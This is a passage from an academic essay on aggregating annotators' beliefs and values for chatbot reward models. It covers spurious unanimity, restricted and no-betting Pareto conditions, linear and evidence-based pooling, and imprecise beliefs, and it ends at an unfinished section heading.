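Person 1 thinks $E$ more likely than not and prefers $c$, so both brackets are positive and their product is positive. Person 2 thinks $E$ less likely than not and prefers $c'$, so both brackets are negative and their product is also positive. Both people therefore prefer $a$.

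Their agreement depends on pairing each person's beliefs with that person's values. Someone with person 1's beliefs and person 2's values would have one positive and one negative bracket, and would prefer $b$.

Any difference in beliefs is enough for this construction, even if both people are on the same side of one half, because Savage's framework lets us divide events as finely as we like. Suppose one annotator gives growth a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.6. Let $E$ be the event that the bypass would bring growth and a fair ten-sided die lands on 8 or lower. If both treat the die as independent of the town's future, the first gives $E$ a probability of 0.56 and the second gives it 0.48. These probabilities are on opposite sides of one half, so if the annotators also disagree about which of two outcomes is better, some pair of acts will produce spurious unanimity. Mongin concludes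 that such cases proliferate whenever beliefs differ and values conflict.

This claim covers all conceivable acts, but chatbots rarely recommend acts that depend on dice. The agreement can also be weak. If each annotator gives their preferred outcome a utility of 1 and the other 0, the second annotator gains only 0.04 from $a$ and would pick it about 51 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. How often real responses attract strong agreement for opposite reasons is an empirical question.

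*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a more natural case, in which people are choosing a rule for voting on an amendment. Some favour the amendment and believe that more than two-thirds of voters do too. The rest oppose it and believe that more than two-thirds of voters oppose it too. Everyone supports a two-thirds rule because each camp expects to win under it.

Unlike Mongin's impossibility theorem, the argument from spurious unanimity doesn't assume that the observer maximises expected utility. It uses expected utility to describe the individuals' reasons, but assumes only that the observer has reasons and takes them from the individuals. Mongin suspects that similar cases arise in any theory where beliefs and desires are reasons for action and can vary independently, though he doesn't investigate this. He grants that the argument is less sharp than a theorem.

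### Do the premises hold?

A developer could resist the first premise by defending a general rule of following unanimous labels, rather than each result the rule produces. Similarly, people who accept an election want a reason for holding elections, not a separate reason for each winner. But the developer would have to explain why the rule should cover agreement for opposite reasons, which is the point in dispute.

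Mongin supports the second premise by observing that a taste for books does not entitle anyone to more public money for libraries. A smoker may also prefer to keep smoking when stopping would be better for them, so satisfying a preference is not the same as improving someone's welfare. These examples show that a preference can be a weak or incomplete reason, but the argument works only if it is no reason at all. If people's conflicting reasons leave the question open, even a slight reason to give everyone what they prefer would settle it. Mongin describes tastes as one consideration to balance against others, which seems to give them some weight.

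The third premise comes from defenders of the Pareto principle, who think the observer should add nothing to what individuals supply. Real developers add a good deal, including medical data and weights for different people. An observer who sums expected utilities with chosen weights already has a principle for settling conflicts, and in the bypass example that sum favours the bypass. So the argument is most effective against people who think unanimity needs no further defence, and less effective against those who accept the Pareto principle as a consequence of a wider theory.

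Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end L's old way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The people he calls cynics welcome the first effect but regret the second, because they fear that better-off people will demand more political influence. The sentimentalists welcome the second effect and regret the first. If each group values the effect it likes at 3 and the other at −1, both groups support the bridge, with a net value of 2. Mongin thinks the observer should not endorse this agreement either.

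Here his conclusion seems too strong. Both groups will get exactly what they expect, and any weighted average of their net values is 2. Most political compromises combine measures that different parties want for different reasons, and we don't usually think this discredits them. We might object to the cynics' motive, but then we would be objecting to their values, not to the mismatch between the groups. In the original story, by contrast, at least one group's forecast is wrong. This suggests that conflicting forecasts undermine agreement more than conflicting reasons in general do.

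A debate in political philosophy supports the same conclusion. Many political liberals hold that a law must be justified by reasons all citizens can share. Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, defends the rival "convergence" view, which allows citizens to have different reasons for the same law. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* also defends this view but describes it as a minority position. Convergence directly challenges Mongin's demand for common reasons. But religious and secular citizens can support a law for their own reasons without either group relying on a forecast that the other group's reasons contradict. Convergence therefore supports the agreement between cynics and sentimentalists better than the agreement about the bypass.

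### Consent, bets and paternalism

The most direct defence of spurious unanimity is that adults may take their own risks. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, imagines two investors who know they are trading only because their beliefs differ, and whose trade harms nobody else. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, whose proposals he answers, object that such a bet makes both incomes less predictable. It also cannot raise both expected incomes under any single set of probabilities. Duffie replies that the investors know this and want to trade anyway, and asks what entitles society to stop them.

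He also doubts that beliefs deserve different treatment from tastes. Suppose an investor has beliefs $q$ and utility function $v$, and let $p$ be any other set of beliefs that gives a positive probability to the same states. Then

$$\sum_s q(s)\,v\big(f(s)\big) = \sum_s p(s)\left[\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\,v\big(f(s)\big)\right].$$

The investor chooses exactly like someone with beliefs $p$ and a state-dependent utility. A regulator who bans the investor's trades as bets but allows the other person's as insurance has to distinguish between people who behave identically. Duffie adds that regulators could suppress useful trade by mistake, since speculators also gather information and take on risks that others want to shed. He is more open to intervention where gambling addiction has a demonstrable neurological basis.

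Crès and Tvede (2018) formalize the worry about regulators as a theorem in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*. In their example, Ann thinks the oil price will probably be high next year and Bill thinks it will probably be low. Each will have a dollar whether the price is high or low, and they bet their dollars against each other. Cai shares Ann's beliefs but will be nearly broke if the price is low, while Djal shares Bill's beliefs but will be nearly broke if it is high. Cai can insure against a low price by trading with Ann, and Djal can insure against a high price by trading with Bill.

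Neither insurance trade involves disagreement, so a regulator should allow each of them, and then both together. But everyone would end up with the same money as under those two trades if Ann instead bet against Bill and Cai insured with Djal. If the regulator also promises not to withdraw approval when one unrelated pair drops out, it has to allow Ann and Bill's bet. Crès and Tvede prove that the only policy meeting these three conditions is to permit every trade that all parties to it want.

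The condition about unrelated pairs seems the easiest to give up. While Cai and Djal are present, the combined trade insures two people against serious losses, but once they leave, only a bet remains. The theorem is still a problem for a regulator who sees only what each person gives and receives.

Overruling an agreement also raises a worry about paternalism, because an overseer who dismisses everyone's forecasts may substitute their own. A company that did this with a chatbot could impose one forecast on all its users. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) presents ex ante Pareto as an ideal of autonomy, meaning deference to people's own attitudes to risk. But Cibinel calls the unqualified principle dubious where we know that people have false beliefs or much less evidence than we do. He sets aside the staunchly anti-paternalist position that we should defer to them even then.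 He defends the principle where the observer and everyone affected share the same evidence and beliefs, so his defence doesn't cover the bypass or the bridge.

An overseer can sometimes object to a bet without deciding whose forecast is right. Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, describes Alice and Bob, who are considering a $90 pillow. Both think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a limited edition filled with goose down, in which case they could resell it for $150 and share the profit. Otherwise they have to cut it open to settle a bet, with Alice backing polyester and Bob backing feather. The loser pays for the pillow and gives the winner $10. Alice gives polyester a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives feather 0.8, so each expects to gain $1. But under any shared forecast that keeps the 10 per cent figure, their combined expected loss is $75, so at least one of them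 would refuse, as with the bypass.

Qu thinks society should discourage this bet but insists that the overseer keep the 10 per cent figure, because the case for intervening rests on conflicting beliefs and there is no conflict about that figure.

Consent remains a strong argument when a choice affects only the people who make it. It can also matter when it is weak evidence that the choice was wise. Under the two-thirds rule, for example, the losing camp has some reason to accept the result because it agreed to the rule, even though its expectation of winning was no evidence that the rule was good.

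### When are two reasons the same?

Mongin grants that whether unanimity is spurious depends on how we describe people's reasons. The bypass annotators share a reason if we describe it broadly, because each thinks the bypass will probably give them the town they want. But almost no two people share a reason if we describe it precisely, since even people with the same hopes rarely hold exactly the same probabilities. Mongin uses probabilities and utilities as the standard for what counts as a reason, but we still have to decide how closely they must match for two people to share one.

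Anna and Dev both recommend light training to the injured runner, and they rank the outcomes in the same order. Anna favours training mainly because she is fairly sure that the injury is a strain, and Dev favours it because he would hate to miss the race. This is a borderline case of agreement for opposite reasons, since their reasons are different but hardly opposite. Even so, Ben, who has Dev's forecast and Anna's values, recommends rest.

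The probabilities and utilities that fit someone's choices may also not be their reasons for choosing. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that its conditions make sense only if these probabilities and utilities are the person's actual rationale. An annotator who follows the rule "always rest an injury" might choose as if they had weighed the odds, even though they never estimated them.

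Shared beliefs do not always prevent the problem if they are vague. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* gives an example of two politicians who accept the same set of probabilities but agree for opposite reasons. A similar case arises with the bypass if both annotators think the probability of growth could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the repair is now worth only 0.3 to each. Neither is willing to judge the bypass at least as good as the repair, annotator 1 because growth might be unlikely and annotator 2 because it might be likely. Yet the average of their values for the bypass is 0.5 at every probability in the range, which is higher than the repair's 0.3. If society may not make a judgment that no individual makes, it cannot rank the bypass at least as high as the repair.

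### What an annotator's label expresses

Most preference datasets record which response an annotator chose but not why. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), participants also chose a reason from a short list that included "more helpful", "more accurate" and "less harmful". The association between the reason chosen and agreement on the label was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.055$). These reasons would not reveal spurious unanimity in the bypass example, because both annotators could honestly tick "more helpful".

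*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. It sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as drawing on outside knowledge or noting that the text leaves something unmentioned. When all four annotators gave an item the same label, two of their explanations were of the same kind 76 per cent of the time in one dataset and 62 per cent in the other. This shows that a shared label is an unreliable sign of shared reasoning, although different kinds of reasoning are not necessarily opposite and the task did not involve preferences.

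Whether agreement for opposite reasons matters depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgment to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the model behaves. OpenAI used annotators for InstructGPT mainly in the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants' labels matched theirs. In this role, unanimity among annotators is not in itself a reason to accept a label. If annotators agree because they interpreted the instructions in conflicting ways, the developer has grounds to clarify the instructions and ask again.

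Authority comes closest to consent. People with authority give others a reason to act because of who they are, not because what they say is correct. A legislature can pass a valid law even if its members vote for it for opposite reasons, so on this reading Mongin's second premise fails. But Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group might acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Developers who want this legitimacy should not remove annotators for disagreeing with each other or with the company.

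If labels are evidence, agreement for opposite reasons counts for much less. Many independent judgments can be stronger evidence than one, but only if they bear on the same question. Annotator 1's label suggests that the bypass will bring growth, while annotator 2's suggests it will not. Neither label supports the other annotator's forecast, but a reward model trained on both counts them as two votes for the same answer.

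Annotators may also disagree about what they are judging. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice would not expose the difference. If labels are treated as evidence, a developer should ask more specific questions and choose annotators who know the subject, and may override a unanimous label when better evidence is available.

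A developer who treats labels as reports of taste has little reason to worry about spurious unanimity. If all annotators prefer the same poem, it hardly matters that one likes the rhymes and another the jokes, because neither preference depends on a forecast that could turn out wrong. But annotators read the poem on behalf of users, so their enjoyment matters mainly as evidence that users will enjoy it too. The developer therefore needs annotators whose tastes resemble the users'.

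Most advice raises several kinds of question. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on different aspects of a response, treating them as evidence about factual accuracy but as authoritative on political controversies. In the bypass example, people who know about traffic could forecast the effects, while a representative group of residents could decide how to weigh growth against quiet. Ordinary labels on practical advice seem to fit the evidence model best, since annotators seldom represent the public and do not bear the consequences. If so, two labels that rest on contradictory forecasts give a developer little reason to recommend the bypass.

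## Weaker Pareto conditions and the ways of pooling they allow

If contradictory forecasts discredit the agreement about the bypass, a natural remedy is to apply the Pareto principle only to agreement that does not depend on them. Mongin considered a version in which unanimous preferences bind the observer only if people also agree on the rankings of probabilities and utilities behind those preferences. This version escapes his impossibility theorem because the proof relies on at least one case of spurious unanimity. Other economists restrict the principle differently, and the restriction they choose affects how an aggregate may combine beliefs.

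### Acts whose probabilities everyone accepts

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, call an act a lottery if everyone agrees on how probable each of its possible outcomes is. Their *restricted Pareto condition* is:

$$\text{if } f \text{ and } g \text{ are lotteries and } U_i(f) = U_i(g) \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } f \sim g.$$

Here $f \sim g$ means that the aggregate is indifferent. If states can be divided finely enough, the condition holds exactly when

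$$p_0 = \sum_i v_i\, p_i \;\text{ with }\; \sum_i v_i = 1, \qquad u_0 = \sum_i a_i\, u_i,$$

up to a constant in $u_0$. The formula for values is Harsanyi's theorem again. The formula for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition mentions only events whose probabilities nobody disputes, yet it restricts what the aggregate may believe about disputed ones.

To see why, suppose everyone gives an event a probability of one half. They are then indifferent between getting $x$ if it happens and $y$ if it doesn't, and getting $y$ if it happens and $x$ if it doesn't. The aggregate must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of one half.

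Now suppose that annotator 1 gives two events $E$ and $F$ the same probability, 0.7, and annotator 2 gives both 0.4, but the aggregate gives $E$ 0.6 and $F$ 0.5. Toss a fair coin, and let $G$ be the event that it lands heads and $E$ happens, or lands tails and $F$ does not. Annotator 1 gives $G$ a probability of $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$. Annotator 2 also arrives at 0.5, but the aggregate arrives at 0.55, which the previous step rules out. The aggregate's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the annotators' probabilities for it. The dependence is linear because a coin toss between events averages everyone's probabilities in the same way. (The published proof uses a theorem of Lyapunov's instead of a coin.)

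The condition does not apply directly to the bypass, since the annotators disagree about growth, but the pooled ranking still compares the two responses. Let annotator 1 have weight $v$ in the pooled belief and $w$ in the pooled values. The probability of growth is then $0.1 + 0.8v$, and the bypass outscores the repair exactly when

$$\big(w - \tfrac12\big)\big(v - \tfrac12\big) > \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

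If the two weights in either pair are equal, the repair ranks higher. If annotator 1 has the same weight in both pairs, the bypass ranks higher only when that weight is above three-quarters or below one-quarter.

The theorem does not require positive weights. An aggregate could give growth a probability of 0.95, higher than either annotator does, by weighting annotator 1 at 1.0625 and annotator 2 at −0.0625. It could also copy one annotator, who would then be a dictator. Gilboa and colleagues note that stronger conditions, like those Harsanyi and Mongin used, exclude both possibilities. A harder problem is that linear pooling can give bad results even with sensible weights.

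### When everyone agrees and the pooled belief is wrong

Linear pooling is appealing because, as Mongin notes, it is equivalent in Savage's framework to a Pareto principle for beliefs, which says that if everyone considers one event more probable than another, so does the aggregate. Mongin's own tentative restriction also implies this principle, provided that the observer maximises expected utility. This is because when people choose between bets on the two events for a prize they all want, their shared judgment of probability gives them a shared preference with shared reasons.

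He then rejects the principle with an example. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 10 per cent. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Let $E$ be the event that they drew an even number of white balls between them, either none or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball gives $E$ a probability of 0.1, because $E$ then requires the other person to have drawn white too. Someone who has drawn a black ball gives it 0.9.

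Suppose both people report that $E$ is improbable. Each of them must have drawn a white ball, so $E$ is certain. Linear pooling gives it 0.1, whatever the weights. The full beliefs show what has gone wrong:

| Balls drawn | Person 1's belief | Person 2's belief | Equal linear pool | Belief given both draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Only person 1's white | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
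| Only person 2's white | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each person has ruled out a possibility that the other considers likely, and averaging restores both. (Geometric pooling gets this case right, because multiplying by zero keeps an excluded state excluded.)

The restricted Pareto condition does not help here. Both people give $E$ the same probability, so bets on it count as lotteries. If they want the same prize, a version of the condition that covers strict preference requires the aggregate to bet against an event that has certainly happened. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* calls this problem "complementary ignorance" and adds that anyone who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition can also see which states each person has ruled out, and could combine that information directly.

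Combining the information means pooling evidence instead of opinions. Suppose two annotators start from even odds that the runner's injury is a strain. One considers where the shin hurts and the other considers the training log, and each arrives at a probability of 0.8. Linear pooling also gives 0.8. But if the two pieces of evidence, $e_1$ and $e_2$, are independent once we fix the true injury, Bayes' rule gives

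$$\frac{P(\text{strain} \mid e_1, e_2)}{P(\text{fracture} \mid e_1, e_2)} = \frac{P(\text{strain})}{P(\text{fracture})} \times \frac{P(e_1 \mid \text{strain})}{P(e_1 \mid \text{fracture})} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid \text{strain})}{P(e_2 \mid \text{fracture})}.$$

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If both annotators had read the same training log, there would be only one piece of evidence, and the probability would stay at 0.8. The annotators report the same probabilities in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can be right in both.

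Multiplying odds can also give the wrong answer, as it does in the urn example, where the two draws are not independent given $E$. The probability of $E$ is 0.82 before anyone draws, and applying the formula to the two reports lowers it to about 0.003, which is even further from the truth than the linear pool. To get the right probability, the observer has to work out what each person saw.

According to Mongin, an observer who follows people's shared judgments is likely to go wrong whenever those people update on private information, don't hear each other's conclusions, and reveal their information to the observer only through their probabilities. If the two people announce their first judgments, each can infer the other's draw and become certain of $E$, and the observer can then safely follow them. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of rounds of announcements is enough in every case.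 Robert Aumann proved a related result in 1976, that if people start from the same probabilities and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, those updated probabilities must be equal.

Annotators usually work alone, as in the case where pooling fails. A developer could ask them what they relied on, or show them each other's evidence and let them label again. The urn example also gives developers who score outcomes a reason not to ignore labels on responses, since those labels may carry information about the facts even if the developer doesn't intend to follow them.

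### Whether one belief could support everyone's preference

A different approach leaves people's beliefs unpooled and asks whether their agreement needs the disagreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, call a person involved in a choice between $f$ and $g$ if the two acts give that person different utilities in at least one state. Act $f$ *no-betting Pareto dominates* $g$ if somebody is involved, every involved person strictly prefers $f$ by their own beliefs, and there is a single belief $p^*$ such that

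$$\sum_s p^*(s)\,u_i\big(f(s)\big) > \sum_s p^*(s)\,u_i\big(g(s)\big) \quad \text{for every involved } i.$$

No annotator has to hold the belief $p^*$. In the bypass example, $p^*$ would have to give growth and quiet a probability above 0.6 each, which is impossible, so the bypass does not dominate the repair. The repair does not dominate the bypass either, because both annotators prefer the bypass. The criterion therefore leaves the two responses unranked.

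Anna and Dev's agreement about light training passes the test, since both would recommend it if they put the probability of a strain at 0.9. Gilboa and colleagues give a similar example, in which a founder thinks her company has a 90 per cent chance of success and an investor thinks it has a 30 per cent chance. She wants to shed risk and he is willing to carry it, so the deal doesn't depend on their different beliefs. Both would gain from it at either probability or any in between.

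A theorem gives another way to run the test. A supporting belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the involved people, $f$ has the higher weighted sum of utilities in at least one state. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks a person, and the first player wins whatever that person gains from $f$ in that state. A random choice of state is a shared belief and a random choice of person is a set of weights, so the equivalence follows from the standard minimax theorem.

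With equal weights, the repair beats the bypass in both states, so the unanimous preference for the bypass fails the test for a supporting belief. In general, a unanimous preference fails exactly when some weighted sum of utilities ranks the rejected option at least as high in every state. This is the same conflict with statewise dominance that made the bypass a problem. The test uses only utilities, so a developer who had annotators' labels for responses and their values for outcomes could apply it without learning their probabilities.

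Its main weakness is that it is sensitive to states that nobody believes in. The bypass example could include a third state, in which the bypass brings growth to the outskirts and quiet to the centre and is worth 1 to both annotators, though both give this state a probability of zero. A shared belief that gives it a probability above 0.2, and splits the rest evenly between the original states, would make both annotators prefer the bypass, so the bypass would then dominate. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the states must be chosen carefully, but they defend allowing any shared belief by arguing that two people who contradict each other may both be wrong.

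Qu requires the supporting belief to keep every probability that all the individuals agree on. The third state therefore keeps its probability of zero, and the bypass fails again. The drawback is that the developer must know the annotators' beliefs, and the urn example shows that a probability can mislead even when everyone agrees on it.

Limiting the test to averages of people's beliefs would also deal with the third state, but it would exclude more agreements. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Amy gives three states the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while Bruce gives them 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375. Amy prefers $f$ to $g$ because she thinks state 1 is more likely than state 3, and Bruce prefers it because he thinks state 2 is more likely than state 1. The belief (0.325, 0.375, 0.3) supports both preferences, but no average of their beliefs does, because both consider state 3 at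 least as likely as state 2. With the example's payoffs, an aggregate that averages their beliefs and adds their values with equal weight scores $f$ at 3.3125 and $g$ at 3.3375, so it ranks $g$ higher even though their agreement on $f$ passes the no-betting test.

The impossibility returns if a complete ranking has to respect every case of no-betting dominance. In the earlier example, annotator 1 cares only about Sunday opening at the library and annotator 2 cares only about heating the pool. Only annotator 1 is involved in the choice between the library plans, so their own belief is enough to support their preference, and the plan that relies on growth dominates. By the same reasoning, the pool plan that relies on quiet dominates. An aggregate that maximises expected utility cannot follow both. Gilboa and colleagues do not state this impossibility, though it follows from their definition,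 and they do not propose a complete ranking. A reward model gives every response a score, so a developer could use their criterion to vet particular agreements but not as a general rule for scoring.

### Ranking options under every reasonable belief

The no-betting test can fail to support the bypass, but it can never favour the repair. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) goes further by setting aside what people prefer under their own beliefs. It assumes the planner knows that some people's beliefs are distorted but not whose, and it counts any weighted average of the individuals' beliefs as reasonable. Given a weighted sum of utilities, one option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if its expected sum is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one.

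With equal weights, the criterion ranks the repair above the bypass, because the repair scores higher whatever the probability of growth. This ranking holds for any weight on annotator 1 from 0.375 to 0.625. At a weight of 0.7, the repair scores 0.6, while the bypass scores 0.66 if the probability of growth is 0.9 and 0.34 if it is 0.1, so the criterion does not rank them.

A second version doesn't require choosing weights. An option is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ by belief. This version works well for bets, because people can transfer money. If growth has a probability of 0.9, the bypass is worth 0.9 to annotator 1 and 0.1 to annotator 2. The repair alone would leave annotator 1 worse off, but the repair plus compensation worth 0.4 from annotator 2 would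 give them 1.0 and 0.2. Without compensation, the bypass does not count as inefficient. A chatbot's advice rarely comes with compensation, so the version with weights seems more useful for reward models.

The criterion cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares, and it often gives no ranking. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening when it identifies neither efficient nor inefficient options. They intend it for disagreements caused by psychological biases such as overconfidence, and they exclude disagreements between people who started from different but reasonable assumptions. Many disagreements between annotators may be of the second kind, and a developer who applied the criterion to them would override people without evidence of bias.

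When people agree on a statistic, the criterion allows only beliefs consistent with it. Every motorist may know the average accident rate and still expect to be safer than average. No belief consistent with that rate implies that they all are, so the criterion can support a seat-belt law even if every motorist would choose to drive without a seat belt.

Under a stricter proposal, which Gilboa and colleagues credit to Gabrielle Gayer, a unanimous preference counts only if each person would keep it under everyone else's beliefs. The bypass fails this test, since annotator 1 would value it at only 0.1 with annotator 2's forecast. Anna and Dev's agreement also fails, because Anna would recommend rest if she shared Dev's forecast of 0.5. This test is too cautious, because if we weight Anna's and Dev's values equally, light training does at least as well as rest at every probability from 0.5 to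 0.9, and the belief-neutral criterion recommends light training.

### Conditions that settle the weights

Developers who want a complete ranking will probably return to averages, and then they need a reason to choose one set of weights over another. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, derive the weights from discussion. In their model, each person repeatedly replaces their belief with an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by how much they trust each person, including themselves.

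Suppose annotator 1 trusts both annotators equally, while annotator 2 puts three-quarters of the weight on their own view. After one round of averaging, their probabilities of growth are 0.5 and 0.3, and with further rounds both approach 0.37. Annotator 2's starting belief gets twice the weight of annotator 1's. That weighting may be right if annotator 2 is well informed, but the procedure would give the same result if annotator 2 were merely stubborn. People can average their values in the same way.

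Discussion can lead to different results under different updating rules, so Billot and Qu use a two-part Pareto condition to select among them. Let $p_0$ and $u_0$ be the belief and values that result from the discussion. The aggregate must rank $f$ at least as high as $g$ if every person would do so using their own belief and $u_0$, or if every person would do so using $p_0$ and their own values. The condition holds exactly when $p_0$ and $u_0$ are weighted averages of people's initial beliefs and values, respectively.

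If $u_0$ weights the bypass annotators equally, the bypass gets 0.5 and the repair 0.6 under each annotator's belief, so the aggregate must choose the repair. Unlike the restricted Pareto condition, this one doesn't need a supply of events with agreed probabilities, so it works with a finite list of states. But both parts refer to the aggregate's belief or values, so a developer can check the condition only after proposing a pooling. In the urn example, the two people would also average 0.1 with 0.1 and never discover that $E$ is certain.

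An earlier restriction by the same economists, called belief-proof Pareto, also leads to averaged beliefs, so *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* groups their 2021 result with the restricted Pareto theorem. If the weights are equal, the repair again ranks first, and the rule again fails to account for private evidence.

Florian Brandl fixes the weights completely. His rule in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* ignores anyone who is indifferent between all options, rescales everyone else's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and then uses

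$$p_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i, \qquad u_0 = \sum_i u_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of people who remain. The rule gives the bypass 1 and the repair 1.2.

The main axiom, *restricted monotonicity*, applies when society is indifferent between $f$ and $g$ and one person is indifferent between everything. If that person comes to prefer $f$ to $g$, and their new belief gives each outcome of both acts the same probability that society's belief did, then society must also prefer $f$. Without the condition on probabilities, the person could break the tie for reasons that contradict those of others who prefer $f$, as annotator 2 might do by joining annotator 1 in favour of the bypass.

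Under another axiom, society's ranking can depend on people's expected utilities but not on acts that everyone finds equivalent to others already under consideration. The remaining axioms require society to be indifferent between two acts if everyone is, respond continuously to changes in preferences, treat people alike, and not let anyone impose a belief.

The rescaling makes the ranking depend on outcomes that may be irrelevant to the choice. In the example, the repair leads a quiet town for certain by 1.2 to 1. If the possible outcomes also include a toll on the main road, which annotator 1 values at −1 and annotator 2 at 0, annotator 1's rescaled utilities become 1 for growth, 0.8 for the repair and 0.5 for quiet. A quiet town for certain then leads the repair by 1.5 to 1.4. A chatbot faces an open-ended range of outcomes, so its developer would have to decide which extremes set each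 annotator's scale. Equal treatment also means that a traffic engineer's forecast counts no more than anyone else's.

### Pooling values without pooling beliefs

All of these averaging rules determine both values and beliefs. Marcus Pivato and Élise Flore Tchouante argue in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that choosing values is an ethical problem and choosing beliefs is an epistemic one, and that a single theorem need not solve both. They therefore look for a Pareto condition that constrains only values.

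One weaker Pareto condition uses events about which even people with very different beliefs nearly agree. One person may expect traffic on the main road to average about 30 kilometres an hour next year, and another may expect 50. If their forecasts are reasonably smooth, both will still assign a probability close to one half to the third decimal digit of the average being even, and they will agree more closely about later digits. *Almost-objective uncertainty* describes a sequence of ways to divide up the states along which everyone's probabilities converge to the same numbers. The Pareto condition applies only to preferences in the limit of such a sequence. It holds exactly when the aggregate's values are a weighted sum of individual values, and it doesn't restrict the aggregate's belief.

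For the bypass, this leaves the probability of growth open, so there is a definite verdict only when the weights are close to equal. The lack of a verdict in other cases limits a developer who has only labels but helps one who has traffic records, because the result lets the developer take values from annotators and probabilities from the best available evidence. Ordinary annotation can't test the condition, because annotators don't label responses whose effects depend on the tenth decimal place of a traffic speed.

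A separate condition on beliefs covers only acts with two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. If the people maximise expected utility, it makes the aggregate's belief a weighted average of theirs. The urn example also counts against this condition, because the two people agree about the prize and both would bet against $E$. But a developer can reject the condition on beliefs and keep the one on values.

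### Annotators who cannot decide

The proposals so far assume that people can compare every pair of options. A counterpart of the Pareto principle also covers people who cannot: the aggregate may judge $f$ at least as good as $g$ only if someone does. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* shows that when people can hold ranges of probabilities and their values are independent, the aggregate must either give weight only to the values of people whose beliefs are precise and identical, or copy a single person's values.

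As a remedy, the paper restricts the mirror principle to cases where people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. The bypass annotators have different tastes, so the restricted principle doesn't apply directly to their choice, but it still constrains the aggregate's range of beliefs. Whichever probability distribution we pick from each person's range, the aggregate's range must contain some weighted average of those we picked. The bypass annotators' exact forecasts are 0.9 and 0.1, so the aggregate's range must include at least one probability of growth between those figures. If the aggregate weights their values equally, it prefers the repair at every probability in that interval.

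To apply the paper's numbers to the injured runner, suppose Anna's probability of a strain runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and Ben's from 0.2 to 0.3, and both value missing the race at 0.7. Light training is at least as good as rest only if the probability of a strain is 0.7 or more, so neither is willing to judge it at least as good. An aggregate that adopted the single probability 0.8 would judge training better, even though 0.8 is within Anna's range. The restricted principle excludes that aggregate because it requires an aggregate to include at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

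If Anna and Ben shared a range of probabilities, the aggregate would have to keep the whole range, because averaging a probability with itself gives the same probability. Earlier work by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon applied the ordinary Pareto principle to people with common tastes, and required only that the aggregate's beliefs be averages of individual ones. Under that requirement, an aggregate could replace a shared range with one exact figure, which would express more confidence than any annotator had.

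People can also be unsure what they want. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies lotteries with known probabilities. Each person has a set of utility functions and judges one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. In this setting, the mirror principle does not lead to an impossibility. If all the functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, the principle holds exactly when, for every choice of one utility function from each person, some weighted sum of those functions is in the aggregate's set.

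Suppose Anna thinks missing the race could be worth anything from 0.6 to 0.8, while Ben thinks anything from 0.2 to 0.4. An aggregate that used only the value 0.5 would satisfy the principle, because 0.5 is a weighted average of any figure from Anna's range and any figure from Ben's. So would an aggregate that copied Anna's whole range and ignored Ben, since the theorem allows weights of zero. The principle does not help with the bypass, where the annotators disagree about probabilities.

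An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, so it always ranks one response above the other or ties them. To preserve annotators' indecision, a developer would have to let them decline to choose, and then keep several scores for each response, each calculated from a different combination of the annotators' beliefs or values. If those scores ranked two responses differently, the chatbot could show the user both and explain what the choice depends on.

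## Learning facts after preferences have been pooled

Facts that annotators disagreed about can become known after developers have pooled their judgments. For example, the runner gets a scan, or the council's study of the bypass arrives. Each annotator would then change their forecast, and the aggregate needs a rule for changing too. One rule gives more weight to annotators who predicted the facts better, while another keeps each person's weight constant and updates a single pooled belief.

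### Weights that follow the forecasts

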